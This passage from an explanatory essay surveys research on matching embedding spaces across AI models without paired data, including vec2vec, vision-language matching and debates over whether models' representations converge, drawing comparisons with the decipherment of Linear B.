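The second requirement rules out translations that lose information, but not ones that are consistently wrong. Someone who swapped two consonants throughout the grid and then swapped them back would also end up where they started. Requiring translation to preserve the similarities rules out many of these consistent errors. Jha and colleagues found that all of these requirements were necessary, since removing any one of several components reduced the accuracy for one pair of models from 91 per cent to zero.

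They tested each translation by checking whether the nearest embedding in the target model belonged to the same text. In the table, GTE, E5 and Stella are built on BERT, an older language model, while GTR and Granite are built on other models.

| From, to | Test passages like the training data | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stella, GTE | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite, GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
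| GTE, GTR | 91% | 95% | 12% |
| GTR, E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| E5, GTR | 82% | 80% | 1% |

The program chose among 8,192 passages, 800 tweets or 8,192 records, so guessing would be right about 0.01 per cent of the time for passages and records and 0.1 per cent for tweets. The first row is less impressive than it looks because Stella and GTE are so alike that the right text came first every time without translation. For models with different foundations, untranslated embeddings did no better than guessing. A standard matching method also scored zero on these pairs, even though it received embeddings of the same texts from both models.

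These results are much better than those for distant languages in 2018, but the method was unstable. With models built on different foundations, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80 per cent accuracy in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs. The method also needed a lot of data. Accuracy was 1 per cent with 10,000 embeddings on the GTE side and 81 per cent with 50,000.

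Translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, were between 0 and 72 per cent correct. Qwen has about 4 billion parameters and GTE roughly 110 million. Translations between them were 92 per cent correct in one direction and 88 per cent in the other, among 1,024 candidates. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations, which include rotations.

Once the embeddings are in familiar coordinates, existing tools can turn them back into rough text. Jha and colleagues tried this on 50 emails from the energy company Enron. A language model judged that, for some pairs of models, up to 80 per cent of the reconstructions revealed something about the original. That is an easy standard, because any leaked information at all was enough. Still, one message about an expense report came back as one about an expense statement, which would be useful to an attacker.

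### Matching pictures to words

Two language models are trained on much the same kind of text, so it is not very surprising that their embeddings have a similar shape. Matching a language model with a model trained only on pictures is harder. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match classes of pictures with their names, using only the distances within each set. Pictures of cats should be closer to pictures of dogs than to pictures of planes, and the same should be true of the words.

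Let X be the table of distances between the picture classes and Y the table of distances between the words. The task is to find the pairing π that makes the two tables agree best, which means minimising

Σ (X_ij – Y_π(i)π(j))²

over all pairs of classes i and j. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (2018) had used the same idea for translation. Nothing has to be rotated, since distances are the same in any orientation. With ten classes there are 10! = 3,628,800 pairings, and a computer can try them all.

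Most combinations of models did better than the 10 per cent expected from chance. The best image model, DINOv2, reached 80 per cent on one set of ten classes and 100 per cent on another. Only the best possible pairing was useful. In one comparison, three methods that found only a fairly good pairing got 18 to 38 per cent of the classes right, while the two that always found the best one got all of them right. In the grid, by contrast, most errors affected only a single sign.

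Schnaus and colleagues also matched larger sets of up to 100 classes, though accuracy fell as the sets grew. They used the true pairing to choose classes whose distances agreed, so these tests show that some large sets can be matched, but not that a set chosen without knowing the answers could be matched.

Their untrained networks are a further reason for caution. When the researchers shuffled which word went with which picture, the agreement between the distances fell, as expected. It also fell for networks with random settings and for raw pixels, although it was weaker there to begin with. Photographs of farm animals tend to have green backgrounds, so some of the shared structure is in the pictures themselves and a model doesn't have to learn it.

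In the most realistic test, the program sorted unlabelled pictures into ten groups by similarity, then matched the groups to ten words. In the best case, it labelled 51 per cent of the pictures correctly. Programs trained on labelled pictures do far better, but this test involves both of the decipherers' problems, sorting the signs and then giving them values.

### Are models converging?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these matches occur because networks' representations converge on the same statistical model of the world as the networks improve, whatever data they were trained on. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things, as pictures and texts would be different shadows of one reality. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more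 tasks leaves less room for models to differ.

Their main measure was the share of neighbours that two models have in common:

S = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares two models by finding each item's k nearest neighbours in both and calculating the fraction they share. If three of the ten photographs nearest to a picture of a horse have captions among the ten nearest to the horse's caption, that item scores 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. On pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models.

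In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that model size alone can produce some of this trend. Larger models have longer lists of numbers, and many measures of similarity rise with the length of the list even when the numbers are random. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so a model with more layers has more chances to score well by luck. Decipherers who compared Linear B with more than 300 Minoan signs likewise had more chances to find a match by luck.

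Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which picture went with which caption and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. If c is the score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

(s – c) / (1 – c)

or zero if s is below c. With a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.36, it is about 0.06.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how closely each score followed the language model's ability:

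| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | All similarities at once | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The fit after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours | Who is near whom | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart items are. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's pupil. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same distances between all items would also have the same neighbours.

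A dispute followed about whether "neighbours" is the right word. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the measures in this comparison differed in two ways. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the others are global and use them. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It treats the n items as towns, joins them with the shortest possible total length of road, which takes n – 1 roads, and counts how many of these roads two models have in common. After the same correction, this count also rose with model size. Agreement weakened, both locally and globally, when a shared link counted only if its length was also similar.

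How much it weakened depends on what "similar" means. They weight each shared link by

exp(–|log D_X – log D_Y| / τ)

where D_X and D_Y are its lengths in the two models. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1 but only 0.00007 when τ is 0.01. Their strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, demands agreement to about one part in ten thousand. Models of different designs would hardly ever achieve that, so the failure at this end is not very informative. The result at the tolerant end is more useful, and it supports the view that models share a rough map of what is related to what.

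Knowing roughly which items are close to each other may be enough for matching. When Schnaus and colleagues paired ten classes using only lists of nearest neighbours, they got 59 per cent right on one set and 70 per cent on the other. Using distances, they got 70 and 79 per cent.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we can't say whether representations converge without stating which differences to ignore. If we ignore any difference that a linear transformation can remove, two models can match trivially. For example, 500 points in 768 dimensions can almost always be mapped exactly onto any other 500, even if the pairs are shuffled. If we ignore only rotations and mirror images, models of different sizes generally won't match. Two models can also agree on one collection of inputs and differ on others.

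*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that there is no consensus on what the models are supposed to be converging to, and that representations depend on the test data as well as on the model. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) questions whether similarity can show what a representation is about, because a chance correlation and a real reference to the world may look the same. That objection has less force against the neighbour results, which survived the shuffling, but agreement between two models still doesn't establish what either model's representations refer to. Two readings of a tablet can agree because both are copied from the same mistaken edition, and models trained on overlapping web pages have a similar problem.

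### Concepts without a human counterpart

Alignment can give meaning only to things that have a counterpart on the other side. Suppose the Italian list in the worked example also contained *campanilismo*, an exaggerated attachment to one's own town, at 290°. After the correct turn of 100°, it lies at 190°. Its nearest English word is "house", 40° away, but the nearest Italian word to "house" is *casa*, 1° away. *Campanilismo* therefore has no match under the rule that each word must be the other's nearest. A program that took the nearest word without this rule would translate it as "house".

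An unmatched item could be a new concept or a rare word that the model learned badly, and the distances alone would not show which. Scholars have a similar problem with the undeciphered signs of Linear B, most of which are too rare to test.

Schnaus and colleagues think that matching without paired examples is very unlikely to work for concepts such as "freedom of speech", which appear in text but have no picture. Huh and colleagues similarly note that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. A model trained on measurements that people cannot perceive might therefore have concepts that would not align with ours at any scale.

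A few unmatched concepts would do little harm to the rest, because the others would still fix the rotation, but many would be a serious problem. The program that matched Linear B words to Greek did noticeably worse when about half the words had no partner, and alignment can fail completely when the words on each side don't correspond one to one, as with English and Finnish. Nobody knows how a large AI model compares with these cases. The experiments on embeddings don't help much, because every test passage and picture class had a partner by design. The two training sets for vec2vec had no passages in common, but they covered the same kinds of subject.

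People could still understand a concept without a counterpart. Its position among concepts they already understand would partly describe it, although such a description can be unhelpful, as with *campanilismo*, which lies between "boat" and "house". Researchers who have the model can also look at the texts that activate the concept, much as the picture on the tripod tablet showed what *qe-to* was when no known Greek word fitted. If people could learn to recognise the cases, they could name the concept, just as English could borrow *campanilismo*. This would be difficult if the examples had nothing in common that a person could see.

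### What would count as a new tablet

The tripod tablet was a good test because Ventris had settled the sound values before anyone could read it. A good fit between two sets of embeddings doesn't meet this standard, because the alignment was chosen to make them fit. Conneau and colleagues used average similarity, which is a sensible way to pick the best of several runs, but the best run can still be wrong.

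The nearest equivalent so far is Jha and colleagues' test of vec2vec on tweets and medical records. They had trained it only on questions and passages from Wikipedia and did not adjust it for the new texts. Between models with different foundations, it found the right tweet 53 to 100 per cent of the time and the right medical record 1 to 60 per cent. Even 1 per cent is about 80 times better than chance, so the translation had captured something general, but it was much less reliable on unfamiliar material. For the Qwen tests, Jha and colleagues trained a new translator, so the result shows that the method works on another pair of models but does not test whether an existing translation holds up on new text.

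They also tested whether the translated records kept their medical meaning, using a list of 2,673 disease descriptions. A record counted as correct if at least one of the ten descriptions nearest to it applied to the patient. For models with different foundations, 9 to 36 per cent of translated records were correct, against 3 to 20 per cent of untranslated ones. When the same model embedded both the records and the descriptions, the figure was 76 to 100 per cent. So most of the medical meaning was lost, although some survived for diseases that never appear in the training text, such as alveolar periostitis, an inflammation of a tooth socket.

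Researchers can do a stronger test on a model they can run. Suppose an alignment implies that a direction in the model's representations means "three". The researchers could write down what should change when they strengthen that direction, such as the model describing a four-handled pot as having three handles, and then check the prediction on sentences that weren't used in the alignment. They could do this the same day, whereas Ventris had to wait for Blegen's team to excavate evidence that tested his decipherment this well.
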